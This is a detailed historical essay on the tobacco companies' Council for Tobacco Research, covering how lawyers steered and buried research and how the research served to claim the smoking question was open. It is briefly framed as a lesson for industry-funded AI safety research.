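# Industry-controlled safety research: the Council for Tobacco Research and its lesson for AI safety research

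## The 1953 cigarette scare and the founding of the research council

From 1954 to 1998, the main cigarette companies in the United States jointly paid for a research body, founded as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) and renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964. The council had no laboratory. It gave grants to scientists at universities, medical schools and hospitals, who published thousands of papers. Over the same decades, the companies told smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful, and cited the council as evidence that they were looking for the truth.

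Much of the research was sound, so fraud in the laboratory cannot explain what went wrong. Writers on AI now ask how a body can fund real science and still mislead the public, because the companies that build the most capable AI models also fund and carry out much of the research into whether those models are safe. Some proposals would require each company to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety, but they leave open who chooses the research questions.

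### The evidence by the end of 1953

Lung cancer was a very rare cause of death in 1900. By 1935 it killed an estimated 4,000 Americans a year, and a decade later the estimate had nearly tripled. Cigarette smoking had started to rise earlier. Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900, more than 1,300 in 1930 and more than 3,000 in 1950. These figures come from *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D.*, the Harvard medical historian's 2004 testimony as an expert witness for the US government in its lawsuit against the tobacco companies. Brandt was arguing for one side, but he had read the private papers of the companies' public relations adviser, and he quotes them at length.

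Smoking and lung cancer had increased together, but this was weak evidence that one caused the other, and doctors had other explanations. X-rays and better diagnosis might be finding cancers that earlier doctors missed. People were also living longer, and cars and asphalt roads had spread over the same years as cigarettes. In the 1930s, surgeons such as Alton Ochsner in New Orleans noticed that nearly all their lung cancer patients smoked, but each surgeon saw only his own patients, who might have had something else in common.

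Researchers dealt with that problem by adding a comparison group. A case-control study starts with people who have a disease, finds similar people who do not, and compares what the two groups did earlier in life. In May 1950 Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St. Louis, and Evarts Graham, a well-known chest surgeon, published a case-control study of 684 lung cancer patients from hospitals around the country. Although Graham smoked heavily and had doubted the link, he and Wynder concluded that long and heavy cigarette smoking was at least one important factor in the rise of the disease. In Britain the statistician A. Bradford Hill and the physician Richard Doll reached the same conclusion that year from nearly 650 patients, almost all of them smokers. Many healthy men smoked too, so the finding rested on the difference between the patients and the comparison group.

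Case-control studies are prone to bias. A man with lung cancer may overstate how much he smoked, and an interviewer who expects a link may press harder for one. Brandt reports that Doll and Hill kept the diagnosis from their interviewers for that reason. In 1952 they published again, with nearly 1,500 cases, and checked rival explanations, including the petrol in cigarette lighters. They also considered whether some inborn trait makes people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer. They knew of no evidence for this, and they pointed out that it would not explain the recent rise in the disease.

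A cohort study avoids the problem of memory by recording who smokes among people who are not yet ill, then following them to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill set one up with about 40,000 British doctors, but did not publish its first results until 1954.

The last piece of evidence in 1953 came from a laboratory experiment published in *Cancer Research* in December. Wynder and Graham painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and a large share of the mice developed cancerous tumours. The experiment tested whether the tar could produce cancer in living tissue, which no survey of patients could do. Because mouse skin differs from human lung tissue, the experiment could not show that smokers get cancer in the same way, but it did remove the objection that the link was only statistical.

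Brandt counts at least five published epidemiological studies by late 1953 and thinks the researchers had a "categorical understanding" of the link. He was a government witness looking back, but people at the time wrote similar things. In September 1953 Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called the association "so strong as to be considered proof within the everyday meaning of the word." That February, Claude Teague, a research scientist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the literature for his employer and written that clinical data tended to confirm the relationship.

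Official bodies moved more slowly. In 1957 a study group of the main American cancer and heart organisations declared the causal link proven beyond reasonable doubt. In 1959 the US Surgeon General called smoking the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer, and his successor's advisory committee published its famous report in 1964. Brandt himself accepts that there were important sceptics in the early 1950s. A careful scientist could therefore reasonably and honestly ask for more research in the winter of 1953, but it was much harder to justify telling smokers that they had nothing to fear.

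### The Plaza Hotel meeting

*Time* reported the findings in an article called "Beyond Any Doubt" and *Reader's Digest* in one called "Cancer by the Carton", and cigarette sales and tobacco share prices fell. Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, called the heads of the other companies to a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953. Liggett was the only large company to decline. The heads of the industry had not met as a group since 1939, when they stopped after a conviction for price fixing, and they knew that a joint plan might lead to another antitrust case.

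The tobacco executives had come to hear John Hill, whose firm, Hill and Knowlton, would run their public relations. Hill had quit smoking in the 1940s. The firm's first assessment of the job reads: "There is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it". It is in the papers Hill gave to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, which opened to researchers decades later. The firm expected scientific doubts to remain for a long time and wanted the public to feel safe in the meantime. It also told the companies to stop competing over health, because calling one brand safer implied that the others were dangerous. They had advertised this way for years, as in Camel's slogan "More Doctors Smoke Camels Than Any Other Cigarette".

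The executives proposed a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information", which would put out reassuring material about health. Hill doubted that this would work, because a campaign that simply called the harm unproven would look self-interested. He advised the companies to sponsor new research, and the word "Research" went into the committee's name. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that Hill persuaded the company heads that they would do better to support science than to shun it. Four of the executives accepted his programme on 15 December, and on 28 December the group approved the new committee.

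Before the Plaza meeting, according to Brandt, many researchers had urged the companies to give their money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that only an independent assessment would convince anyone. Garland had made a similar point in September, when he wrote that the industry had an unusual opportunity to support impartial research. The companies chose instead to set up their own body. This was arguably their most important decision, because a gift to the National Cancer Institute would have given them no say over the director, the staff or the press releases.

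### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the council in an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which Hill and Knowlton executives had written. It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. According to *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on the tobacco industry reference site Tobacco Tactics, it reached about 43 million people.

The companies made four claims about the science in the advertisement: research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer; the authorities did not agree on the cause; there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes; and the statistics against cigarettes, whose validity numerous scientists questioned, could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. The first is true. The second and third had some merit in January 1954, depending on how many authorities must agree and what counts as proof.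 The claim about equal force was wrong by any standard, since Doll and Hill had looked for another feature of modern life that would fit the data in two rounds of work and had not found one. Readers of the advertisement could not tell the accurate claims from that one.

The companies then accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business, and promised to always cooperate with those who safeguard public health. They pledged money for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". They also promised that a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would lead the research, with advice from a board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette industry.

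A smoker who read both halves of the advertisement would conclude that the question was open and that honest people were on their way to settling it. The companies could therefore cite the research as reassurance before anyone had published a result.

### The parts of the council, and who chose whom

Fourteen organisations founded the council, according to Harmon McAllister's testimony in the same lawsuit, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.* McAllister joined the council's staff in 1983 and became its Scientific Director in 1991. He testified for the companies, so his account helps balance Brandt's, though he knew the early years only from the files. Seven of the founders made cigarettes: American Tobacco, Benson & Hedges, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and United States Tobacco. The others were mostly associations of tobacco growers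 and warehouses. The member companies paid for everything. After the council became a non-profit corporation in 1971, representatives of the cigarette makers formed its board of directors and set its budget each year.

The first chairman, Timothy Hartnett, had just retired as head of Brown & Williamson, and every chairman until 1991 was a retired tobacco executive. W.T. Hoyt, who ran the office, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. The office was one floor below Hill and Knowlton's in the Empire State Building. Lawyers were involved from the first month. When the Justice Department wrote to ask about the plan in January 1954, Hahn replied that the committee would not act as a trade association and was taking advice from its members' own lawyers or their nominees. This was prudent given the price-fixing conviction, but Brandt adds that the legal committee was also concerned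 about lawsuits by smokers.

Clarence Cook Little became Scientific Director in 1954, and his credentials matched what the Frank Statement had promised. He was a biologist, a former president of the universities of Maine and Michigan, and the founder of the Roscoe B. Jackson Memorial Laboratory. According to Brandt, a group of Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists selected him. Little favoured the constitutional hypothesis, which Doll and Hill had considered in 1952, and told the press on his appointment that he was "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". He wanted the council to pay for what he called pioneer research into the basic origins of cancer and heart disease, and warned that studies centred on cigarettes could hold that work back. He also claimed, without evidence, that tobacco was good therapy for nervous people.

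Little may have been sincere. He already believed that heredity explained a good deal of cancer, and he asked for an unusually high standard of proof, so he would have steered research away from cigarettes without instructions. The people who hired him could have predicted this from his public statements.

His deputy was Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, which sugar companies had set up in 1943 to fund research supporting their position. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the new post put Hockett in a position to teach the tobacco companies how the sugar industry had handled science. This claim is an inference from his career, but a reasonable one.

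The last part was the Scientific Advisory Board, the outside scientists who reviewed applications for the council's ordinary grants, called grants-in-aid. McAllister testified that no member had ever worked for a tobacco company and that all except the Scientific Director held posts at universities, hospitals or other research institutions. Brandt testified that the council invited sceptics to join. Both can be right, because a scientist who had never worked for the industry could still be chosen for his opinions. The board also showed some independence. By mid-1956 the executives wanted a more aggressive publicity campaign, and the board strongly opposed taking part. In 1958 the companies created the Tobacco Institute, a separate body for lobbying and publicity, which let the council keep its scientific appearance.

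### From 1954 to 1998

The main dates, mostly from McAllister, are these:

- January 1954: the companies announce the council. It awards its first grants that summer, and the first papers appear in 1955.
- 1958: the companies set up the Tobacco Institute.
- January 1964: the Tobacco Industry Research Committee becomes the Council for Tobacco Research. (Tobacco Tactics gives March.)
- 1971: the council incorporates under New York law.
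- 1997: the companies agree with several state attorneys general to support legislation that would end the council, and its chairman suspends new grants.
- May 1998: the companies settle a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota on terms that require them to dissolve the council.
- 6 November 1998: the council dissolves. The Master Settlement Agreement, which the companies reached with a larger group of states later that year, also requires it to close.

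The Minnesota case forced the council to close before the Master Settlement Agreement, though histories often credit the agreement. The last grant money went out in March 1999. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, in 2006 the judge in the federal racketeering case barred the companies from rebuilding such a body in form or function.

### Who decides, and what do they gain?

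For most of the council's forty-odd years, nobody there had to falsify anything for it to be useful to the companies, so it makes little sense to look only for bad studies. It is more productive to follow a piece of research from the first question to the newspaper headline and ask at each step who decides and what that person gains. The steps include choosing the topic and the scientist, renewing the money or letting it lapse, deciding whether and when to publish the results, and describing them to reporters.

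The people who make these decisions can gain very different things from them. Little gained a national platform for ideas he already held. A university biologist with a grant-in-aid got money for work he probably wanted to do anyway, and had no reason to think he was helping to sell cigarettes. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, Brandt (2012) argues that the industry's campaign depended on creating such conflicts of interest between companies and academic scientists. He writes that several other industries have since followed the same approach.

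In a document dated 15 December 1953, one day after the Plaza meeting and before the council existed, Hartnett wrote that cancer research could be only half of the answer and that the other half, public relations, was "basically a selling tool". He added that one of the roughest hurdles would be how to handle "significantly negative research results" if the research produced any.

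## The research that the companies' lawyers ran or stopped

Hartnett's worry about "significantly negative research results" soon became a legal one. Smokers began suing the cigarette companies in March 1954, and in 1964 a lawsuit named the council as a defendant too. In an American civil case each side can demand the other's relevant papers, a procedure called discovery, so a jury might see the results of an unwelcome experiment from a company's files. The companies also needed scientists who would testify for them. The council's ordinary grants were a poor way to find them, because the Scientific Advisory Board judged applications at least partly on scientific merit. From the mid-1960s the lawyers ran their own research programmes.

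The fullest catalogue of these programmes is *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, which the US Department of Justice filed in 2003 in its racketeering case against the companies. It is one party's case before trial, and its commentary is hostile to the companies throughout. It is useful for the letters and memos it quotes, many of them written by the companies' lawyers.

### How a Special Project came about

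Frederick Haas, the general counsel (chief lawyer) of Liggett, described the plan in a November 1965 memo. By then he worked with the general counsels of the other five large companies. They would suggest research to the council's staff, who would judge whether its board of outside scientists was likely to approve it. If approval looked unlikely, if there was no time to wait, or if the board had already refused, the project would go ahead separately, as a "Special Project", with extra money from the companies.

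Two outside law firms, Shook, Hardy & Bacon in Kansas City and Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan in New York, made many of the recommendations about which scientists to fund. From the mid-1960s Shook, Hardy & Bacon kept databases of the literature on smoking and health, which helped its lawyers find scientists whose views suited the defence. The companies' own lawyers and the council's staff also proposed scientists. In 1970, for example, Hockett asked a Philip Morris lawyer to support a scientist for a second year.

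One of the law firms then wrote to the general counsels, and each replied for his company. A company could decline. In 1986 Philip Morris agreed to pay for one project "provided it is also approved by four other companies".

The project then went to the council's Scientific Director for review. A council employee testified that she could not recall him rejecting anything the general counsels had approved. William Shinn of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, though, said at a 1978 meeting that the council had acted as a "front" for the projects and had, in rare cases, refused. But Edwin Jacob, of the New York firm, told the general counsels in 1981 that a project the director disliked became a "lawyers' special project" instead, so the director's opinion determined which account the money came from.

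When a project was approved, the law firm told the council how to fund it, and the companies usually split the cost by market share. The council gave the project a number and paid the scientist or his university from a bank account used only for these projects. Between 1966 and 1990 the companies put in a little over $18 million, nearly two-thirds of it from R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris. By comparison, the council had given more than $223 million in research grants by 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). The lawyers therefore chose a small part of the research, and most of the money went through the board. But $18 million was still a large sum for the lawyers' purposes, because a trial or a hearing needs only a few witnesses.

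The scientists could publish their results, and a Shook, Hardy & Bacon lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that the research was not secret. But the council asked them to acknowledge their funding in different words from those its grant holders used. According to the US Department of Justice, the wording did not disclose that the industry had requested the work for its own purposes. The council also left Special Projects out of its annual reports, which it sent to medical editors, university deans and libraries. A reader unaware of the difference between the two acknowledgements could easily assume that the board had chosen both kinds of research.

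Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, defended the separation in 1967. He wrote that the lawyers had "deliberately isolated" the board from research it might find controversial or adversarial, and he wanted to keep it isolated to preserve its integrity. He had a point, since scientists cannot be blamed for advocacy work they never see. But the arrangement also let the companies attach the council's reputation, which rested on the board, to research the board had not seen.

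### The lawyers' special accounts

The money for Special Projects passed through the council's accounts. The lawyers also kept funds at their own firms. The most important was Special Account No. 4, which Jacob's firm managed until 1986 and Shook, Hardy & Bacon managed afterwards. All six companies paid into it from 1969 until at least 1989. It paid for research, consultants' fees and the expenses of expert witnesses.

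In a 1975 memo to Liggett's president, Haas wrote that Account No. 4 secured doctors and scientists who could appear at congressional hearings and in lawsuits. He added that the work paid for by the lawyers' accounts had been extremely important in defending lung cancer cases. To leave few traces, the companies' general counsels agreed at a January 1978 meeting not to discuss the account's details in writing. Anyone with questions was to telephone, and a company that had not answered a letter by a stated date would be counted as agreeing.

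At a meeting in 1981, Jacob explained why the lawyers kept some work out of the council. They feared discovery of work by one scientist, Charles Spielberger, and wanted legal protection for work by another, Domingo Aviado. "We did not want it out in the open," he said. According to notes of the meeting, Arthur Stevens, Lorillard's general counsel, complained that science had become secondary to the lawyers' interests.

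The special accounts also funded large grants to universities, including $2 million over five years to Washington University in St. Louis, starting in 1971. Shinn thought the money for Harvard Medical School had been a major public relations "plus". Harvard's scientists could do excellent research and still be useful to the companies in this way, so an outsider would not have learned from the quality of the work why the companies paid for it.

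*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, found that scientific merit played little role in the selection of outside projects. The study used documents from Brown & Williamson, its British parent British American Tobacco (BAT) and other tobacco interests, which the researchers got from an anonymous source, Congress and the private papers of a former BAT officer. Memos between lawyers were an important part of this material. They are good evidence of how lawyers chose research but much weaker evidence about the ordinary grants.

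The Brown & Williamson files also suggest that lawyers did not approve every grant. In March 1977 the company's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, wrote that he was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council had paid for tests on mice, including an attempt to produce tumours with smoke condensate. Jacob had not known about the tests either. Still, in 1978 the board's chairman, Sheldon Sommers, thought the lawyers' influence was so heavy that he proposed a new name, the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research", and said that he was close to leaving.

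### Four scientists and what they were for

The council had turned down an application from Richard Hickey. In October 1968 Alexander Holtzman, a Philip Morris lawyer, recommended him for a Special Project. Hickey wanted to finish analysing some data, and Holtzman wrote that Hickey was willing to prepare a statement for Congress if the companies put him in a position to do so. Holtzman thought he would make "an excellent witness". The companies were still paying Hickey in 1979. In 1986, when he no longer had a university post, Shook, Hardy & Bacon recommended ending the project and paying him $12,000 from its special account for a year as a consultant. Hickey's case comes closest to a plain exchange, because Holtzman's recommendation linked the money to a statement for Congress.

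The board also turned down Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at the University of London, in 1969. A consultant to the council then suggested him to Shook, Hardy & Bacon for a study of whether emotional temperament is related to cancer, starting with rats bred for neurotic traits. This was close to the constitutional hypothesis that Little favoured. Eysenck received Special Project money through 1986 and payments from Account No. 4 in the late 1970s. The board itself gave him grants between 1973 and 1976. It may have changed its mind on the merits, or the earlier Special Project may have given him the results and standing he needed to apply successfully. By 1978 the lawyers had him on a list of industry witnesses.

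Carl Seltzer, of the Harvard School of Public Health, argued that smoking does not cause heart disease. In 1974 the lawyers recommended $50,000 for his work as a Special Project and noted that his publications were already valuable to the industry. They were still renewing his funding in 1988. When he visited Australia in May 1979, newspapers and television stations there quoted him widely, and a Shook, Hardy & Bacon lawyer reported to Pepples that colleagues there had judged the visit "a great success". Seltzer told the Los Angeles Times that the council had supported all kinds of research, some of it contrary to the companies' interests.

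In 1981 the council turned down an application from Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University. The lawyers then paid for his research on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. He said that nobody had restricted his findings and that there had been no quid pro quo. That may well be true. In 1978 he had co-written an article that called it dubious for doctors to advise giving up cigarettes completely, and the companies had little reason to pressure someone who had already published that opinion.

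These scientists were most useful to the companies in groups, because a listener might take their opinions as independent. In September 1978 a House subcommittee on tobacco held a hearing on smoking in public places. Nine witnesses testified, and all said there was no good evidence that smoke harms nonsmokers. According to the US Department of Justice, Account No. 4 had paid eight of them, and the ninth had a Special Project. An R.J. Reynolds document from that November called the session "a structured hearing with only one side presented".

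### Privilege over research

Two rules of American law let a party keep some documents out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Neither rule protects an ordinary laboratory report, so the companies' lawyers tried to give such reports a legal purpose.

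In 1979 Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer at Brown & Williamson, drew up a plan for handling research reports from BAT. One scientist, acting as the general counsel's agent, would receive all of them and set aside those on smoking and health. BAT would not separate papers for litigation from the rest before sending them. In January 1985 BAT began sending "contentious" reports to Robert Maddox, a private lawyer in Louisville, instead of to Brown & Williamson's scientists.

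In a letter attributed to him, Richard Binns, the former manager of BAT's research centre in Southampton, called the procedure the "Maddox farce" and complained that the legal department wanted changes to research documents. He was supposed to give his staff a "managerial explanation" for the changes that did not mention the lawyers. "I am not prepared to lie to staff for very doubtful reasons," he wrote.

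Other companies used similar methods. Liggett put its work on a less hazardous cigarette under its legal department and named it the "Law Department's XA Project". Roy Morse, who ran research at R.J. Reynolds in the early 1980s, said that studies paid for through Jacob counted as privileged and could not be used in court, "so they could do projects that they could bury if they chose."

Courts rejected many of these privilege claims, but mostly in the late 1990s. In 1997 a federal court in New York ruled that the documents on Special Projects were not privileged, because the companies had made them for public relations and any use in litigation was "merely an incidental benefit". In 1998 a court in Washington state applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or a fraud, and found that the companies had used Account No. 4 to conceal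 problematic research. In March 1998 a Minnesota judge ordered the companies to release every document for which they had improperly claimed privilege. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused to halt the release.

These were rulings on documents, and some required much less proof than a verdict would. In 1996, a federal court in Kansas required only a prima facie showing of fraud, meaning enough evidence to support the claim if nobody rebuts it. An appeals court overturned an earlier ruling against the companies, made in New Jersey in 1992, for procedural reasons. Still, several courts ruled against the companies, which is hard to explain as one judge's hostility. The companies had stopped using the council for Special Projects around 1990, before the main rulings. Their privilege claims eventually failed, but had kept much of the research out of view for a generation.

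### What the companies stopped

Pepples explained in 1978 why a cigarette maker would rather have the council do research than do it in-house. A responsible manufacturer had to know the state of the science but could not risk having its own work "turn sour". A bad result from an independent scientist would do less damage than one from a company laboratory, which could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit".

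American Tobacco had faced the same problem in 1965, when its two senior research managers proposed a programme of biological experiments. An internal memo set out the objection. In court, the company argued that it studied tobacco and smoke, its own field, and left biology to independent scientists. No jury had yet found a company negligent for doing so. If it now began animal research, it would be claiming that it was competent to do it, and a jury could ask why it had not started in 1953, after the mouse-painting experiment. By this reasoning, each year of delay made it riskier to begin. One of the managers conceded that he did not want to weaken the company's position.

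The companies also had a joint understanding, which they called the "gentlemen's agreement". Any company that found a way to make a safe cigarette would share it with the others, and none would experiment on live animals in its own American laboratories. Documents from several companies mention the agreement, so it probably existed in some form, but several companies broke it. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's head of research, argued that rivals were already doing biological work, and in 1981 R.J. Reynolds learned that Philip Morris had kept animals in the United States for at least three or four years.

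The best-known case is R.J. Reynolds's laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, which its staff called the "Mouse House" and where scientists studied how smoke causes emphysema. A report that R.J. Reynolds commissioned rated this work the company's most important research on smoking and health. In October 1969 a Philip Morris scientist visited and saw ten to twelve people doing animal experiments. According to the US Department of Justice, the president of Philip Morris complained in 1970, and R.J. Reynolds closed the division in a single day, dismissed its 26 scientists and destroyed years of research.

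A September 1970 memo by David Felton, a BAT scientist, supports part of this. Wakeham told him that Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, had telephoned Alexander Galloway, his counterpart at R.J. Reynolds, who denied that his company was doing such work. Galloway then visited his own research department and found that it was, and a sudden reorganisation closed the biological section. Felton was reporting at second hand, from a man with a grievance against the agreement, but he wrote in the same year and confirms the telephone call and the closure. Murray Senkus, who had directed research at R.J. Reynolds, later testified that the company did in-house biological testing for only three of his 28 years there.

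Philip Morris moved some of its own research abroad and tried to avoid keeping records of it in the United States. In 1970 it bought INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, which Wakeham had described as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Staff in the United States sent tobacco samples through Switzerland to avoid direct contact with the laboratory. Thomas Osdene, a senior research official, wrote himself instructions to keep documents in Cologne and to have important letters sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. Another scientist, James Charles, testified that the American staff read INBIFO's reports and then returned them to Germany.

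Nicotine was especially sensitive, because the companies denied that smoking was addictive. In 1980 William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, wrote that research on how nicotine affects the mind "is where our attorneys least want us to be". The company allowed some of the work, but he warned that his group must not draw attention to it. In the early 1980s two of its scientists in Richmond, Virginia, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever to receive nicotine, a standard test of whether people are likely to abuse a drug. DeNoble told a House subcommittee in 1994 that the company made them withdraw a paper that a journal had already accepted, and that it closed their laboratory in 1984.

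A Philip Morris note of October 1991 shows a decision of this kind being made. Researchers funded by the company were testing whether the body turns nicotine into nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that includes potent carcinogens. At first they found no chemical trace of this in smokers' urine, and the company agreed that they could present the result at a conference. Then the trace appeared in one smoker out of ten. The scientist agreed to leave that smoker out of the abstract, and the funders approved the money. When three more smokers showed the trace, the funders decided to let the poster go ahead on the basis of the abstract already submitted and to end the project. Their stated reason was that the results came from inside the industry and nobody else had them. This is a clear example of selective sharing, because the experiment was real but visitors to the conference would not have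 seen the results from the four smokers who had the trace.

The council's own office helped to withhold a result at least once. In July 1963, while the Surgeon General's committee was preparing its report on smoking, Yeaman cabled a BAT lawyer that W.T. Hoyt, who ran the council's office, had agreed not to show the board a certain report until Yeaman gave notice. The report came from the Battelle laboratory in Geneva, which was studying the effects of nicotine on the body.

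A hamster study that the council funded is harder to judge. Freddy Homburger, who ran a private laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, exposed the animals to cigarette smoke in the early 1970s and classed growths in their larynxes as cancer. He later said that Hockett and a lawyer for the council pressed him to use a milder word and warned him that he would get no more money if he refused. In the council's favour, pathologists do disagree about when an early growth becomes cancer, so both sides may have been sincere. The paper was also published, in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in 1974. But the council, unlike a journal referee who objects to a diagnosis, could end Homburger's funding.

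British companies worked differently for a time. Their joint body, the Tobacco Research Council, ran a laboratory at Harrogate in Yorkshire, where scientists found that smoke condensate painted on mice caused tumours, and published the result. British scientists who toured the American industry in 1964 noticed the contrast and reported that lawyers were "the most powerful group" there on smoking and health. In 1970 Felton told Wakeham that the British body did not want American scientists as members because it feared that American lawyers would follow them in.

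The difference was probably due more to the risk of lawsuits than to the companies' character, since British companies faced far less of that risk at home. BAT was exposed to American lawsuits through its subsidiary Brown & Williamson, and American lawyers influenced its decisions. In 1974 BAT considered printing a warning on its English packets that smoking causes lung cancer. David Hardy of Shook, Hardy & Bacon advised against it, arguing that an American jury that saw the warning would no longer believe Brown & Williamson's claim that nobody had proved this. In 1983 BAT's lawyers heavily edited the annual research review of the British companies' joint body, citing the lawsuits in the United States.

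## How the research was used to claim that the question was open

The council's grant holders wrote for other scientists, and few smokers saw their papers. Smokers and their doctors heard about the research from booklets, newsletters, press releases and advertisements, many of them produced by public relations firms.

### Publicity before results

In April 1954, a few months before it awarded any grants, the council sent more than 170,000 American doctors a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which collected statements from scientists who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1955 an interviewer on the television programme *See It Now* asked Little whether anyone had identified a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, and he said no. Wynder and Graham had published their experiment with tobacco tar and mice about eighteen months earlier, so Little's answer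 was defensible only if "agent" meant a single chemical isolated from the tar.

The council's annual reports were more sober. They listed the grants and summarised the resulting papers, and in the early years Little added his own assessment of the evidence. A medical editor who leafed through one would have seen a long and mostly accurate list of university scientists working on cancer, heart disease and lung disease.

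By 1968 the Tobacco Institute was publishing the industry's newsletter for doctors. In October of that year, Carl Thompson of Hill and Knowlton sent the Institute instructions for choosing its stories. He wrote that the most important stories were those that cast doubt on the theory that smoking causes disease, and that headlines should call out the point: "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!" An editor could follow this rule for choosing stories without printing anything false, because it governed only which studies the newsletter covered.

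The Tobacco Institute could speak more freely than the council. When the Surgeon General's committee reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the Institute's president, George Allen, replied that the report was not the final chapter. In 1970 the Institute ran a newspaper advertisement headed "The question about smoking and health is still a question." In it, the Institute told readers that the industry had paid for a large part of the research and that a board of independent scientists had full authority over the council's programme. By then the companies' lawyers had been choosing the council's Special Projects for about four years.

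The companies could claim that the question was open whatever the scientists they funded found. They needed only a study in progress to say that the matter was unsettled, whereas they would have needed a study with supporting results to say that cigarettes were safe. If a grant holder found nothing, they could say that research had to continue. They could say the same if he found that smoke damaged lung cells, because he still had not explained how it caused cancer in people. Science always leaves something unexplained, and the Frank Statement had not specified any finding that would count as proof. At the 1978 meeting where Shinn called the council a "front", Robert Seligman of Philip Morris noted why the companies should keep spending on research: "to show that we don't agree that the case against smoking is closed."

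The claim that the question was open depended on the research being respectable. Reporters could have ignored a council that funded only cranks, and the companies would have had little use for it. The council's defenders cite its strict review of ordinary grants as evidence of good faith, but that review also made the publicity more persuasive.

Members of Congress heard the same argument for decades. In April 1994 Representative Henry Waxman asked Andrew Tisch, the head of Lorillard, whether he stood by his earlier sworn statement that he did not believe smoking causes cancer. Tisch said he did. Waxman then asked if he understood how isolated that belief made him from the scientific community, and he said yes. James Glenn, who headed the council, also testified to Congress that year.

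### What the companies wrote to each other

The best-known sentence in the tobacco archives, "Doubt is our product", comes from an unsigned 1969 proposal at Brown & Williamson for a publicity campaign on smoking and health. Historians often attribute the proposal to John Burgard, a marketing executive. The author thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. He also thought it was the most the company could offer, because it had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for anyone's health.

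The same author called the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction", and he may have meant it. The proposal is therefore strong evidence that marketers at Brown & Williamson wanted the public to see a controversy, but much weaker evidence that they knew smoking causes lung cancer.

On 1 May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, wrote to its president, Horace Kornegay, that the industry had relied on a single strategy for nearly twenty years. He described it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending the right to smoke without urging anyone to start, and encouraging objective research as the only way to settle the question. Panzer was writing to a colleague who already knew the strategy, so he had little reason to exaggerate. SourceWatch, a wiki on public relations and lobbying, reproduces the passage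 from the court's findings in the federal racketeering case.

Panzer also thought this "holding strategy", as he called it, was no longer enough. He discussed a new campaign, the Roper Proposal, to persuade the public that other explanations of disease were at least as probable as smoking. One was the constitutional hypothesis, which Little had long favoured and the lawyers were already paying scientists to study. The other was that air pollution, viruses, food additives and hazards at work contribute to the same diseases. His memo therefore suggests that the companies could use any favourable results they got to replace general doubt with a specific rival explanation.

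Many scientists who worked for or advised the companies had accepted the link long before. In 1958 three scientists from the British industry, one of them David Felton, toured laboratories in the United States and Canada. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer, in the sense that it was a necessary step in the chain of events leading to the disease. Scientists at Liggett, which had stayed out of the council, told them that the council's constant "not proven" statements had thoroughly discredited it. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote that the evidence against cigarette smoke was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

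Senior people at Philip Morris wrote to the president, Joseph Cullman, himself, so the company would find it harder to reply, as Rodgman's could, that the writer was one chemist with no say over its advertising. In January 1964, less than three weeks after the Surgeon General's report, George Weissman wrote to Cullman that the company had to give smokers "a psychological crutch" and a reason to go on smoking. In December 1970 Helmut Wakeham, the head of research, discussed the council's purpose with Cullman. People had described it as a programme to find the truth about smoking and health, but Wakeham thought the companies should be frank with themselves: "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation".

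### What smokers believed, and how much they smoked

In June 1954, around the time the council started work, Gallup found that about nine in ten Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about four in ten thought it was one of the causes. The share who thought so rose to half by 1960, about seven in ten by 1969, and more than nine in ten in the 1990s. Doctors were slow to accept it too. In a 1960 poll for the American Cancer Society, only about a third called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, although the 1957 study group and the Surgeon General had already reached that conclusion.

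According to government figures, cigarette consumption fell from nearly 3,900 per adult in 1952 to about 3,550 in 1954. It then rose to more than 4,300 in 1963 and stayed near 4,000 until the mid-1970s. By 1998 it had fallen to about half its peak.

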